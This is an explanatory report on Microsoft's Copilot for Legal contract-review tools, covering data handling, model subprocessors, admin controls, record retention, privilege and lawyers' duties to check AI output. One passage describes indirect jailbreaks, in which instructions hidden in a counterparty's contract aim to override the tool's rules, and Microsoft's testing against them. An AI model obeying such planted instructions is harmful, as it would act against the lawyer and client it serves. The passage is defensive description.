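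Copilot retrieves only material that the user has permission to open, so it protects confidential files only if the organisation has set its permissions carefully. If every employee can open a folder containing the terms of a secret settlement, Copilot can use those terms in an answer, and a lawyer who copies the answer into a comment could disclose those terms to the counterparty.

Microsoft encrypts the stored data and promises that nobody will use it to train the OpenAI and Anthropic models behind Copilot. Microsoft does use feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to improve its products, and a customer's administrators can review that feedback, so it is safer for lawyers to keep contract wording out of the feedback box.

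Web searches also have different terms. To get current information, Copilot Chat can send a query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft acts as an independent data controller for these queries, which means it decides how to handle the data instead of only following the customer's instructions. A query that names both parties to an unannounced merger could reveal much more than one about liability caps in Ohio.

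A counterparty's file may contain text meant to influence the tool. Microsoft tested Copilot for "indirect jailbreak", in which instructions hidden in a document or other material are meant to override the system's rules. It used hostile prompts, automated classifiers and some manual testing but gives no success rates. UW-Green Bay's *Microsoft Copilot*, a summary for university staff, also lists protection against such attacks without explaining it. In Word, the user has to accept a suggested edit before it enters the contract, which is a further safeguard unless the user clicks "Accept All" without reading the edits.

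### Which company runs the model

In April, Microsoft told administrators that the preview stored no new document data outside Microsoft 365. That statement covers only storage, and another company can still process the text.

GordyK, the customer who worked out the preview's requirements, reported that the Legal Agent appeared only if an administrator had enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. Microsoft's documents don't confirm this, but Microsoft warns in its general instructions on Anthropic that some features work only with Anthropic enabled. The Legal Agent may well have been one of them, though Microsoft doesn't name them.

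It is also unclear which models Copilot for Legal uses, since neither Microsoft's October guide nor Ambrogi's report on the launch names any. For Copilot as a whole, Microsoft lists OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as examples, and matches models to features according to needs such as speed. Microsoft planned to let users choose Anthropic models for ordinary editing in Word starting in May. Lamiroy writes that Cowork selects a model for each part of a task and that Claude is one of the choices. A contract could therefore go to an OpenAI or Anthropic model. Copilot is supposed to show lawyers an indicator when it uses Claude.

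The location of the text depends on who operates the model as well as who made it:

| Model | Operator | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Microsoft | It stays on Microsoft's infrastructure |
| OpenAI model on OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI | It goes to OpenAI as a subprocessor |
| Standard Anthropic model | Anthropic | It goes to Anthropic's servers, mainly in the United States |
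| Preview model with data retention | The model's maker | The maker may store it under its own terms |

Anthropic's servers are in data centres run by Amazon and Google, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor in January 2026, so Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement cover its work for Copilot. Customers no longer need a separate contract with Anthropic.

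OpenAI became a Microsoft subprocessor in July, which gave Copilot users faster access to new models such as GPT-5.6. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told administrators that the setting allowing this would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless they first chose "No users". Turning it off doesn't remove OpenAI's models from Copilot, because Microsoft also runs them on Azure.

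The preview models in the last row need the most care. Microsoft's example is Claude Fable 5, which an administrator can enable. The maker of a preview model may keep prompts and responses, and the maker's own policies apply. Microsoft recommends these models only for testing, so a lawyer shouldn't use one on a client's live contract.

### Data location in the EU and the UK

Microsoft promises European customers that it will generally store and process their data within the EU Data Boundary, which covers the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries, such as Norway and Switzerland. This commitment excludes Anthropic's models, as do Microsoft's promises to process data within a particular country, where those apply. Microsoft therefore set the Anthropic subprocessor option to off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and on by default for most other commercial customers.

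If GordyK was right, a law firm in Paris or London could try the preview only after agreeing to send contract text outside the boundary. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the same problem for a British legal team that analyses draft contracts with Claude in Researcher, another Copilot tool. The team's internal policies, sector rules and promises to clients determine whether it may do so. European data protection law allows transfers abroad under certain conditions, but a client's contract may forbid them.

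European and British administrators have to check another setting, which controls Anthropic models in Excel and PowerPoint and which Microsoft planned to extend to Word in the summer of 2026. It is on by default for organisations that opened their Microsoft 365 account after 25 March 2026, even though the main Anthropic option is off by default there. Organisations with older accounts have to look up their default in Microsoft's notices.

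Microsoft's explanation of how the two settings interact is confusing. The company calls them separate, but it also says on the same page that Anthropic models are unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. An administrator who wants to keep contracts away from Anthropic should therefore check both settings.

Turning off Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the text stays in Europe either. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) reported that Microsoft would introduce "flex routing" for EU and EFTA customers on 17 April. It can send Copilot requests to the United States, Canada or Australia when European data centres are too busy. The data is encrypted in transit, but TechRadar points out that the receiving data centre has to decrypt it to process it. Administrators can turn flex routing off.

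Lamiroy, writing for Belgian lawyers, says the legal features operate within the region. Given these exceptions, that is safe to assume only if the customer has disabled flex routing, OpenAI's own servers and both Anthropic settings. Microsoft hasn't said whether all the legal skills still work with Anthropic disabled, so a European firm would have to test them.

### Who can turn it off

The preview had no switch of its own. Copilot for Legal added one for users in Word, and administrators have several broader controls:

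| Control | Who can use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Legal plugin in Word | User | Stops Copilot from using its legal skills |
| Plugins in Cowork | Administrator | Determines which plugins are available and to whom |
| Anthropic as subprocessor | Administrator | Allows or blocks Anthropic's models, which may disable some features |
| OpenAI as subprocessor | Administrator | Allows or blocks models on OpenAI's own infrastructure |
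| Copilot licence | Administrator | Gives or removes access to the paid assistant, including the legal tools |

The user switch turns off the legal plugin but not Copilot. If a lawyer turns off the plugin and then asks for a summary, Copilot still sends contract text to a model but doesn't use the legal skills. To keep a sensitive contract away from the model, the lawyer has to avoid using Copilot on it.

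The October guide doesn't mention a setting that lets administrators turn the Word plugin on or off. For Cowork, Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork* explains that administrators can use the "Tools" page in the Microsoft 365 admin centre to install a plugin for everyone or only for selected people. A firm could therefore offer the legal plugin in Cowork only to its lawyers. The Word plugin may appear on the same page, but Microsoft's guide doesn't say so.

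Administrators can also limit Anthropic to certain users or groups. Microsoft (2026) announced this option in March and planned to introduce it from late April. Before that, administrators had to allow or block Anthropic for the whole organisation.

### What remains after a review

The Word file holds only part of the record. If the retailer's lawyer accepts Copilot's edit to the liability cap, dismisses another suggestion and asks three questions about termination, only the accepted edit appears in the file, as a tracked change. Microsoft 365 may have stored the dismissed suggestion and the questions elsewhere.

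| Record | Where it is | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | Word file, as tracked changes | Until someone accepts or rejects the changes in Word |
| Comments | Word file | Until someone deletes them |
| Prompts and answers | Microsoft 365 | Depends on user deletions and the organisation's retention policy |
| Dismissed suggestions | Possibly with the stored answers | Not stated |
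| Corrected playbook rules | Not stated | Not stated |

The tracked changes may not show that AI was involved. In the May training video, Word put the trainer's name on comments that the Legal Agent had written. If it labels edits the same way, someone who opens the file later can't tell which changes the lawyer wrote and which the lawyer only approved.

In the preview's transparency document, Microsoft stated that chat logs "are not maintained and are unavailable for download". It left this line out of the later document for Copilot for Legal and didn't replace it with a retention rule for the legal skills.

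The general rules for Copilot therefore probably apply now. Under them, Microsoft stores the user's prompts and Copilot's responses, including citations to the material behind them. Administrators can search these records with Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools, and decide how long to keep them, according to Microsoft's privacy documentation. Users can delete their own Copilot history, but a retention policy may keep a copy they can no longer see. Collab365's *Copilot Cowork plugins move AI from prompts to workflows* reports that Purview's audit logs, retention policies and tools for finding evidence also cover work done in Cowork.

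Even the preview's statement may not have meant that no record existed. Microsoft told administrators at the time that the Legal Agent respected their existing audit controls, so Microsoft 365 may have recorded exchanges even if the Legal Agent kept no chat log of its own. An organisation that used the preview should search Purview before telling a court that it has no records of those exchanges.

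The missing information about playbook rules is a problem for audits. If the lawyer corrected a rule before clicking "Run Review", the original playbook doesn't show the version Copilot applied. A legal department that wants to reconstruct its decisions should save the corrected rules, the original draft and the edited draft together.

### Prompts and drafts as evidence

In American litigation, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, including electronic ones. Stored prompts can be revealing because people tend to type questions to an AI tool that they wouldn't put in a formal memo.

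Suppose the retailer and the supplier later disagree about whether "Fees" includes the charge for support. The retailer argues that it does, because that would raise the liability cap. If Copilot had warned the retailer before signing that the definition left out support, the supplier would want that warning as evidence that the retailer knew. A suggested correction that the lawyer dismissed would be even more useful to the supplier.

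The retailer might be able to withhold these records under legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. American courts also protect "work product", material that a party or its lawyer prepares because of litigation. Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results on AI records.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents that a fraud defendant had created with Claude. The defendant had used Claude to work on defence arguments without a lawyer's instructions, and later gave the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to collect users' data and disclose it to others, left no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.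 He suggested that the analysis might have been different if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use the tool.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over records of her ChatGPT use. The judge treated the records as work product and found that entering material into ChatGPT did not waive the protection, because the program is a tool and not a person, and using it did not disclose the material to her opponent.

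Neither case involved a company's lawyer reviewing a contract. *Warner* would help the retailer little, since the work product rule doesn't apply before anyone expects a lawsuit, which is when lawyers usually review contracts. The retailer would have to rely on lawyer-client privilege. Its claim would be stronger than the defendant's in *Heppner* if its own lawyer had used Copilot to prepare advice, under business terms that forbid training on customer data. The claim would be much weaker if a sales manager had asked the same questions without involving a lawyer, even using Copilot's "legal" skills.

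In a 2026 decision on lawyers' misuse of AI, the UK's Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, warned that putting client documents into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. It named Microsoft Copilot as an example of a closed tool that avoids this risk. The tribunal made this remark in passing and did not rule on Copilot's terms, so it may not protect a firm that has enabled a preview model whose maker keeps the prompts.

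Short retention periods leave fewer records for an opponent to demand, but they also remove evidence that a lawyer checked Copilot's work. An organisation can choose a period in advance unless a rule requires it to keep the records. Once it expects a lawsuit, it generally has to stop deleting relevant material, and in the United States a court can penalise it if it doesn't. It should then tell staff to keep Copilot chats as well as emails and drafts, because an employee who clears the chat history may be destroying evidence.

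## What the lawyer must still check

Microsoft leaves responsibility for the legal result with the user. Its transparency document for Copilot for Legal describes all output as advisory, not legal advice, and warns against relying on any of it "without review by a qualified legal professional". The preview had the same condition. In the guide to the October release, Microsoft tells users they are "solely responsible" for verifying the output and deciding whether to rely on it.

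Yet the same guide describes the "Accept All" button, which makes it easy to skip that step. When Microsoft launched the preview in April, it promised that the agent "handles tedious work, so legal professionals can focus on high-impact decisions", according to ABA Journal's *Microsoft introduces new legal artificial intelligence tool*. But checking the agent's work is also tedious, and doing it properly uses up part of the time saved.

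### How much time is left after checking

Suppose the retailer's lawyer needs three hours to review the supplier's thirty-page draft by hand. The figures below are invented.

| Task | By hand | Copilot with a full check | "Accept All" with no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the contract | 60 min | 60 min | 0 |
| Checking the extracted rules | 0 | 20 min | 0 |
| Comparing the contract with the playbook | 60 min | 40 min | 0 |
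| Writing or correcting edits | 60 min | 20 min | 0 |
| Total | 180 min | 140 min | a few minutes' wait |

Even with the full check, using the agent saves 40 minutes, or 22%, on a three-hour job. Uber, whose lawyers decide on every suggestion, reports a similar saving. The job could take ten minutes only if the lawyer skipped the check.

The lawyer still decides which edits stay, because an accepted suggestion is only a tracked change. "Accept All" can therefore be a sensible first step for lawyers who would rather read the edits in the contract than in a sidebar. Preview users kept only about seven in ten suggestions, so at least some of them were reading the suggestions.

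Approving edits can become a habit. A lawyer who has accepted 28 good edits may barely look at the 29th, especially when a colleague is waiting for the contract. Approving edits also leaves unchecked the clauses that Copilot overlooked.

Experiments suggest that people who check AI output still save time but miss some of its errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had upper-level law students complete six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, the legal research tool Vincent AI, or no AI. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of about 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI. But students using o1-preview failed to catch some invented material before handing in their work. Those using Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI. The students were writing legal documents, not approving edits,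 and both tools are now old.

Training alone may not prevent the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about 85% for the other half. The trial was small and in another profession, but a lawyer reading a confidently worded but wrong finding about a liability cap is in much the same position.

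### What the professional rules require

Lawyers have the same duties when Microsoft's software does the first draft. The American Bar Association applied its model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits, protect client information, supervise the people who use the tool and charge reasonable fees. How much of the output a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task.

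State bars have mostly built on those existing duties. Alabama's 2026 opinion, for example, creates no new duties (National Law Review, *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers*, 2026). Much of the guidance responds to lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that AI had invented. Contracts rarely cite cases, so a lawyer reviewing a contract has to look for other mistakes.

The Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) requires lawyers to check that the output is free from errors and, where applicable, that it "sufficiently advocates for a client's interests". An edit that raises the retailer's cap only to the six-month fallback could be free from errors but still not advocate sufficiently for the client.

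The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further than most states' guidance. It says that competence requires lawyers to keep control of strategy as well as remove false output. In a negotiation, that includes deciding which points to give up. The guidance also calls for more oversight as a tool becomes more autonomous, so a Cowork job that reads a folder of contracts and drafts an email about them needs closer supervision than a single edit in Word. Lawyers also have to reassess a tool periodically, since updates can change how it behaves. Copilot can switch between models, so the results of a test in the spring may not apply to the tool a firm uses in the autumn.

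California's regulators have struggled to define how much checking is enough. The first draft of a new comment on the competence rule would have required a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used for a client, ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules* reported. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objected that such duties, read strictly, would cancel the efficiency that makes agents worth using.

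The second draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires lawyers to exercise professional judgement about "all aspects" of AI use, including inputs and outputs. It requires verification specifically for the legal authorities a lawyer cites. For a playbook review, the reference to inputs matters most, because the playbook and the rules Copilot extracts from it determine every finding. Public comment on this draft closed on 6 August.

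California has also passed a law, effective 1 January 2027, that forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and requires reasonable steps to verify its output, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). In August, Artificial Lawyer asked what "delegate" means (*California SB 574*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight reads the ban as allowing AI to help draft and evaluate documents while the lawyer remains responsible for the legal judgement, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026). On that reading, a lawyer may run a playbook review, check the edits and accept the sound ones, but clicking "Accept All" and sending the file unread looks much more like delegation.

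The law also restricts entering confidential information into AI systems. Captain Compliance, a compliance software company, described an exception for systems that limit access to the lawyer and people the lawyer authorises under a duty of confidentiality. It was writing before the governor signed the bill. Copilot under business terms may fit this exception, but a preview model whose maker keeps the prompts may not.

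In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) sets the standard and lets firms decide how to meet it. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, reminds solicitors that they remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and for the work of people they supervise. The SRA also added sections on AI to its supervision guidance in June. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) notes that under this guidance, it is not enough to have a supervision structure that is written down but not followed. A policy that "a solicitor reviews all AI edits" would fall short if the solicitor has 200 contracts a week and no time to read them.

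The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, the Law Gazette reported, about matters such as inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality. That number is a poor guide to contract errors, because a judge or an opponent can look up an invented case within minutes, but a bad liability clause may go unnoticed until something goes wrong years later.

Mississippi's bar advises lawyers to "trust but verify" AI output. A commentator in the National Law Review calls this misguided and says lawyers should treat output as unverified until they confirm it independently. The choice matters in a playbook review because a trusting lawyer may look only at the suggested edits and skip the topics where Copilot suggested nothing.

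### Who pays for the checking

Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent instructing the AI and reviewing its output, but not for the hours the tool saved. California's guidance takes the same position. New York's bar approved its guidelines on 31 October. Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) summarizes them in its headline as advising lawyers to bill for checking AI but not for the time it saved.

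Hourly billing therefore gives lawyers no financial reason to skip the check. Lawyers who charge a flat fee face more pressure to skip it, because time spent checking reduces their profit. So do in-house lawyers whose employers bought Copilot to save time. The SRA warns in-house solicitors that their organisation's interest in using more AI may conflict with their professional duties.

California also separates general office costs from the costs of one client's matter. The $30 monthly Copilot licence would normally count as overhead, which the lawyer's fee must cover. If a Cowork analysis of one client's contracts used $7 of credits, the lawyer could probably pass on the $7, provided the fee agreement said so. The lawyer would need the client's informed written consent to add a profit.

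### When the user isn't a lawyer

Many companies leave routine contracts to contract managers, procurement staff or salespeople, who get the legal skills in Word by default if they have a Copilot licence. Microsoft expects a qualified legal professional to review the output, but its guide has no step for sending edits to one, so the person who clicks "Accept" may be the last to read the clause before the company signs.

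Lawyers' professional rules help only if a lawyer is involved. If a contract manager works under the retailer's in-house lawyer, that lawyer has to train and supervise the manager. New York's guidelines place "automated systems" in the same guideline as nonlawyers and vendors, so the lawyer has to supervise the tool too. If a sales team negotiates contracts without a lawyer, the rules don't apply to it, and only company policy can require a legal review.

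A useful policy would define when the contract manager needs a lawyer's approval. The manager might accept edits that use the playbook's preferred wording in an NDA on the company's own template. A lawyer would have to approve any fallback wording, any change to liability and any contract above a set value. The company also has to decide who may correct the rules that Copilot extracts, because someone without legal training may not notice that a rule is missing a condition.

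### A checking procedure for one contract

The following steps suit an important contract such as the retailer's software agreement, which costs $240,000 a year.

1. **Find the governing law.** This is the law that a court will use to interpret the contract. Copilot doesn't consider jurisdiction by default, and the playbook may assume a different one. If the retailer wrote its playbook for New York and the supplier's draft chooses English law, someone qualified in England should check the preferred wording. Copilot for Legal has a skill that compares legal positions across jurisdictions, which can help the lawyer prepare questions but can't replace that advice.

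2. **Compare the extracted rules with the playbook.** The lawyer should do this before clicking "Run Review", because every finding depends on the rules. Numbers, conditions, exceptions and the order of fallbacks need the most attention.

3. **Read the contract before the findings.** A lawyer who reads Copilot's analysis first may look only for the problems on its list. Reading the contract first gives the lawyer an independent list to compare with Copilot's.

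4. **Open every topic, including those with no suggested edit.** The lack of an edit doesn't prove that the contract complies. The lawyer should find the wording that satisfies each rule. If there is none, the clause may be missing.

5. **Check each edit for content and tactics.** The lawyer should confirm that the edit changes the right clause, favours the right party and asks for the preferred term before the fallback. Any comment attached to it needs the same attention, since the supplier will read it.

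6. **Work through a few events with real numbers.** Copilot reviews the contract by topic, but a dispute usually involves several clauses at once. For the retailer, good tests are an outage, a data breach and a wish to leave early. The lawyer should work out the result of each one from all the clauses that affect it, including the definitions.

7. **Compare the finished file with the supplier's draft.** The result from Word's Compare function should contain the edits the lawyer approved and nothing else. This catches accidental changes, such as a word deleted while tracking was off. If the supplier returns the file, the lawyer should run the comparison again.

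Step 6 can reveal a problem that a comparison with the playbook would miss. After Copilot's edit, clause 12 limits the supplier's liability to "the Fees for the twelve (12) months before the claim", which matches the number of months in the playbook. But suppose an outage costs the retailer $150,000 and it makes a claim three months after the contract starts. The cap is then probably only three months of fees, or $60,000, the same as in the supplier's draft. It would rise to $120,000 after six months and $240,000 after a full year. A new system may well be most likely to fail in its first months, when the edit gives the retailer the least extra protection. The lawyer can fix this by setting the cap for the first year at twelve times the monthly fee.

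Not every contract needs all seven steps. Under Formal Opinion 512, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set, checked by hand, showed that the summaries were accurate. A company with 500 NDAs on its own template could similarly test Copilot on a sample, check the extracted rules once if it can reuse them, and then read only some of the results in full. It should repeat the test when the playbook or the model changes. This approach is poorly suited to the supplier's draft, because the retailer has not seen its wording before and one missed clause could cost more than a year's fees.

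## What a legal tool inside Word changes for software makers and legal teams

Before a law firm can use a new contract tool, its IT department has to check how the supplier protects client data, the firm has to agree a price, and the lawyers have to learn the program. With Microsoft, most of this is already done. Lawyers draft in Word, their firms have accepted Microsoft as a supplier, and many firms pay for the Copilot licence that now includes the legal skills. Microsoft can therefore win users even if a specialist sells a better tool.

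### The advantage of being there already

Alex Herrity, director of legal operations at Adidas, argued in Legal IT Insider the day after the April launch that Microsoft was "already approved and trusted by IT and procurement" and well placed to win over firms and in-house teams that hadn't yet committed to any legal AI product. Herrity believed most firms and teams were still in that position.

By the summer, 76% of law firms surveyed by the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) were using or exploring Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026). The survey covered more than 500 member firms with 140,000 lawyers. Claude and Thomson Reuters' legal assistant CoCounsel each had 44%, Harvey had 43%, and its Swedish rival Legora had 16%.

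The 76% overstates how many lawyers can open the legal skills today, because a firm that is "exploring" Copilot may have bought only a few licences. The survey also found that 52% of firms had fully deployed a Microsoft Copilot product among their lawyers, but Ambrogi points out that this seems to be the free version, which doesn't include the legal tools. Lawyers who have a licence won't necessarily use the tools either. Few people tried the preview, although firms had to opt in to it.

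Trust in the supplier matters because law firms are nervous about AI. When ILTA asked firms about their biggest security challenges, generative AI appeared on the list for the first time, in second place behind the behaviour of the firms' own staff. A firm that already keeps its client files with Microsoft has less to investigate, but it still has to decide whether contract text may go to Anthropic or OpenAI.

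Price is another advantage, though its size is uncertain. *法律AI独角兽再融37亿，英伟达曾投，ARR半年翻倍* (孙, 2026) reports that Legora serves more than 140,000 legal professionals and has annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions scaled up to a year) of more than $200 million. That is about $120 per person per month, four times the price of a Copilot licence. This is only a rough average, since both figures are minimums and Legora may count people who rarely log in. At these rates, a firm with 100 lawyers would pay about $143,000 a year for Legora and $36,000 for Copilot. If the firm already had Copilot licences, contract reviews in Word would normally cost nothing extra. Law360's *As Law Firms Race To Adopt AI, Cost Concerns Grow* reports that firms find it hard to use high-priced legal technology cost-effectively.

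Microsoft faces competition inside Word from Claude for Word, which runs on Macs as well as Windows. At launch, it came with Anthropic's Team plan at $25 per user per month, according to daily.dev. Microsoft's main advantage over Claude is that customers don't have to buy from a new supplier.

### What the specialists still offer

Herrity was not impressed by the Legal Agent's functions, which he said weren't "blowing anyone away who's already across the specialist tools".

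Legal research is one gap, because a playbook review doesn't supply the statutes and cases needed to judge whether a Californian court would enforce a clause. CoCounsel draws on Thomson Reuters' practical guidance for lawyers and on Westlaw, the company's database of primary law. Microsoft relies on partners such as Bloomberg Law and Trellis for research. Another partner, Descrybe (2026), announced in September that its research service was available within Microsoft 365 Copilot.

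Specialists also handle large collections of documents. Suppose the retailer wants to buy a smaller chain with 3,000 supplier contracts, some of which let the supplier leave if the chain changes hands. Opening each contract in Word would be tedious. movetheneedle.news' *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026) describes how Legora can extract the relevant terms into a table, with one document per row and links to the original wording, and then help draft a list of problems. Copilot for Legal's skills in Cowork overlap with this.

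The companies' support for customers is harder to compare. Legora's founders worked from the offices of Mannheimer Swartling, a large Nordic law firm, while developing their product. Junestrand (2026) writes in *We just raised another $550 million* that Legora now employs more lawyers than software engineers. Microsoft has legal engineers too, but in April one of its customers had to work out the preview's requirements partly by asking Copilot.

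### Four large AI companies in nine months

Microsoft's Legal Agent was part of a rush to bring AI into legal work. In February 2026, Anthropic released its first legal plugin for Claude Cowork and set off a selloff. Legal technology and data companies lost an estimated $285 billion in market value in one trading session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic brings Claude into Microsoft Word* (2026). Investors were reacting to what they expected to happen to profits, as the companies had not yet lost the customers. Later that month, Anthropic announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026) reports that this helped avoid a similar selloff.

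| Date in 2026 | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | First legal plugin for Claude Cowork |
| 10 April | Anthropic | Claude for Word, public beta |
| 30 April | Microsoft | Legal Agent, preview in the United States |
| 12 May | Anthropic | Claude for Legal |
| 25 August | Google | Gemini Enterprise for Legal, preview |
| 17 September | OpenAI | Astra for Law |
| 15 October | Microsoft | Copilot for Legal, general availability |

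Ambrogi counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to launch a legal product in five months. That ranking is correct for Copilot for Legal, but Microsoft previewed Legal Agent twelve days before Claude for Legal launched.

The products have a lot in common. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced 12 plugins for particular kinds of legal work, including one that reviews supplier agreements and NDAs against a playbook, and more than 20 connectors to other companies' legal software. Google's preview started with legal teams at firms including Cleary, Freshfields and Weil, according to the announcement on Weil's website. The News International's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI combined its GPT-6 Astra model with an index of American case law, statutes and regulations. OpenAI's product therefore covers some of the research that Microsoft leaves to partners.

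Google's and Anthropic's products also connect to Microsoft 365, so a customer can keep its files with Microsoft and still use a rival's AI.

### Partners that are also competitors

The legal AI companies Harvey, Legora and DeepJudge supply plugins for Copilot for Legal, though Harvey and Legora also compete with it. Harvey had already been available in Copilot and Cowork since June.

The arrangement lets Microsoft offer research and document management without building them, and it gives a law firm that likes Harvey one less reason to avoid Copilot. It also lets Harvey and Legora reach lawyers who work only in Microsoft's programs.

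Legora now offers more than a plugin. In November it added a way to send requests to the legal team from Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, according to Bar & Bench's *Legora announces integration with Microsoft Teams and agentic search across Microsoft 365*. A sales manager at the retailer could mention "@Legora" in a chat to ask for a contract review. Legora could then search the lawyer's Outlook email and calendar for background, and the lawyer could finish the work in Word. Both employees would be working in Microsoft's programs without using Microsoft's legal skills.

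The specialists also take a risk. Because Microsoft's legal plugin is on by default in desktop Word, a user who types "review this contract" will probably get Microsoft's review unless they ask for Harvey's or Legora's. If Microsoft's review seems good enough, the firm may wonder why it also pays for a specialist's tool.

Harvey and Legora already depend on competitors. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) notes that both built their businesses on language models they don't own, and calls the arrangement increasingly awkward. Harvey, for example, uses GPT-6 Astra to draft documents. OpenAI advertised this in *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), six days after releasing Astra for Law. Microsoft is in a similar but milder position, since Copilot runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell their own legal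 products.

The AI companies present this as cooperation. Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, called it "a better together story" in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*. Specialist legal software companies have responded by working with nearly all of them. Harvey has integrations with Microsoft's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. OpenAI launched Astra for Law with 26 new plugins from legal software companies, and *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists several makers that are also Microsoft partners, such as DeepJudge, Everlaw and Relativity. A specialist that works with every large AI company is less vulnerable if one of them starts to favour its own tool.

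### One tool or several

Practitioners who commented on the Legal Agent in May mostly expected firms to use it alongside other products. Derek Southall, who runs the consultancy Hyperscale Group, said many firms wanted both Microsoft's AI and a broader legal platform, and suggested viewing the Legal Agent as an extension of Microsoft's AI. Adam Curphey, director of innovation at the law firm Macfarlanes, predicted that lawyers would have to use "a package of these things" because AI would be in every program they opened.

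The ILTA survey supports them, at least for large firms. Among firms with 700 or more lawyers, 88% were using or exploring Copilot and 84% Harvey. If both percentages cover the same firms, at least 72% were using or exploring both.

Among firms with fewer than 50 lawyers, by contrast, 59% were using or exploring Copilot, but only 22% Harvey and 6% Legora. Anthropic is the closer competitor among these firms, with Claude at 42%. Many of them may never have had a specialist contract tool, so Copilot for Legal could be their first. The survey covers only ILTA members, which probably take more interest in technology than other firms, and it leaves out companies' own legal departments.

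Herrity expected the specialists to feel pressure but thought many would get more requests for demonstrations, because the Legal Agent would show lawyers what an agent in Word could do. He thought it was too early to predict whether Microsoft would take their customers, but expected to learn a lot over the next 18 months (until about November 2027).

### How the specialists have done so far

Harvey and Legora have grown quickly since the preview opened. The Harvey figures below come from Ambrogi (2026), *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, and the Legora figures come from 孙.

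| | Harvey | Legora |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced | 9 September 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Amount raised | $550 million | $550 million |
| Valuation | $15.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue | Over $400 million | Over $200 million |
| Customers | Over 3,000 | Over 2,400 |

Legora's recurring revenue doubled from $100 million in less than six months, and its valuation rose by 57% between April and October. It announced its new funding six days after Microsoft released Copilot for Legal, so its investors presumably agreed to most of the terms before seeing the release, though they knew about the preview.

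Law firms have also kept buying specialist products. Davis Wright Tremaine, which has more than 600 lawyers, extended Harvey to the whole firm in August, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Legal AI Announce Firmwide Use of Software By Davis Wright Tremaine* (2026). Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption* reports that Addleshaw Goddard decided in November to give Harvey to more than 3,400 lawyers and other staff.

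These announcements are weak evidence about Microsoft's effect. Suppliers and law firms publicise new contracts, but a firm rarely announces that it has let a subscription lapse. Subscriptions can also run for a year or more, so a firm that chose Copilot for Legal in October might still be paying for its old tool.

The Legal Agent competes most directly with smaller products that only compare or redline contracts, so their makers may be more important to watch than Harvey and Legora, which sell broad platforms. Legal IT Insider found it hard to see how the launch could be good news for makers of comparison software. Investors' money also isn't reaching many small companies. Law360 Pulse's *Legal Tech Investors Are Moving Beyond AI Research* reports that a handful of companies took an outsized share of the more than $1 billion raised in the third quarter, and Harvey's round alone accounts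 for up to half of that.

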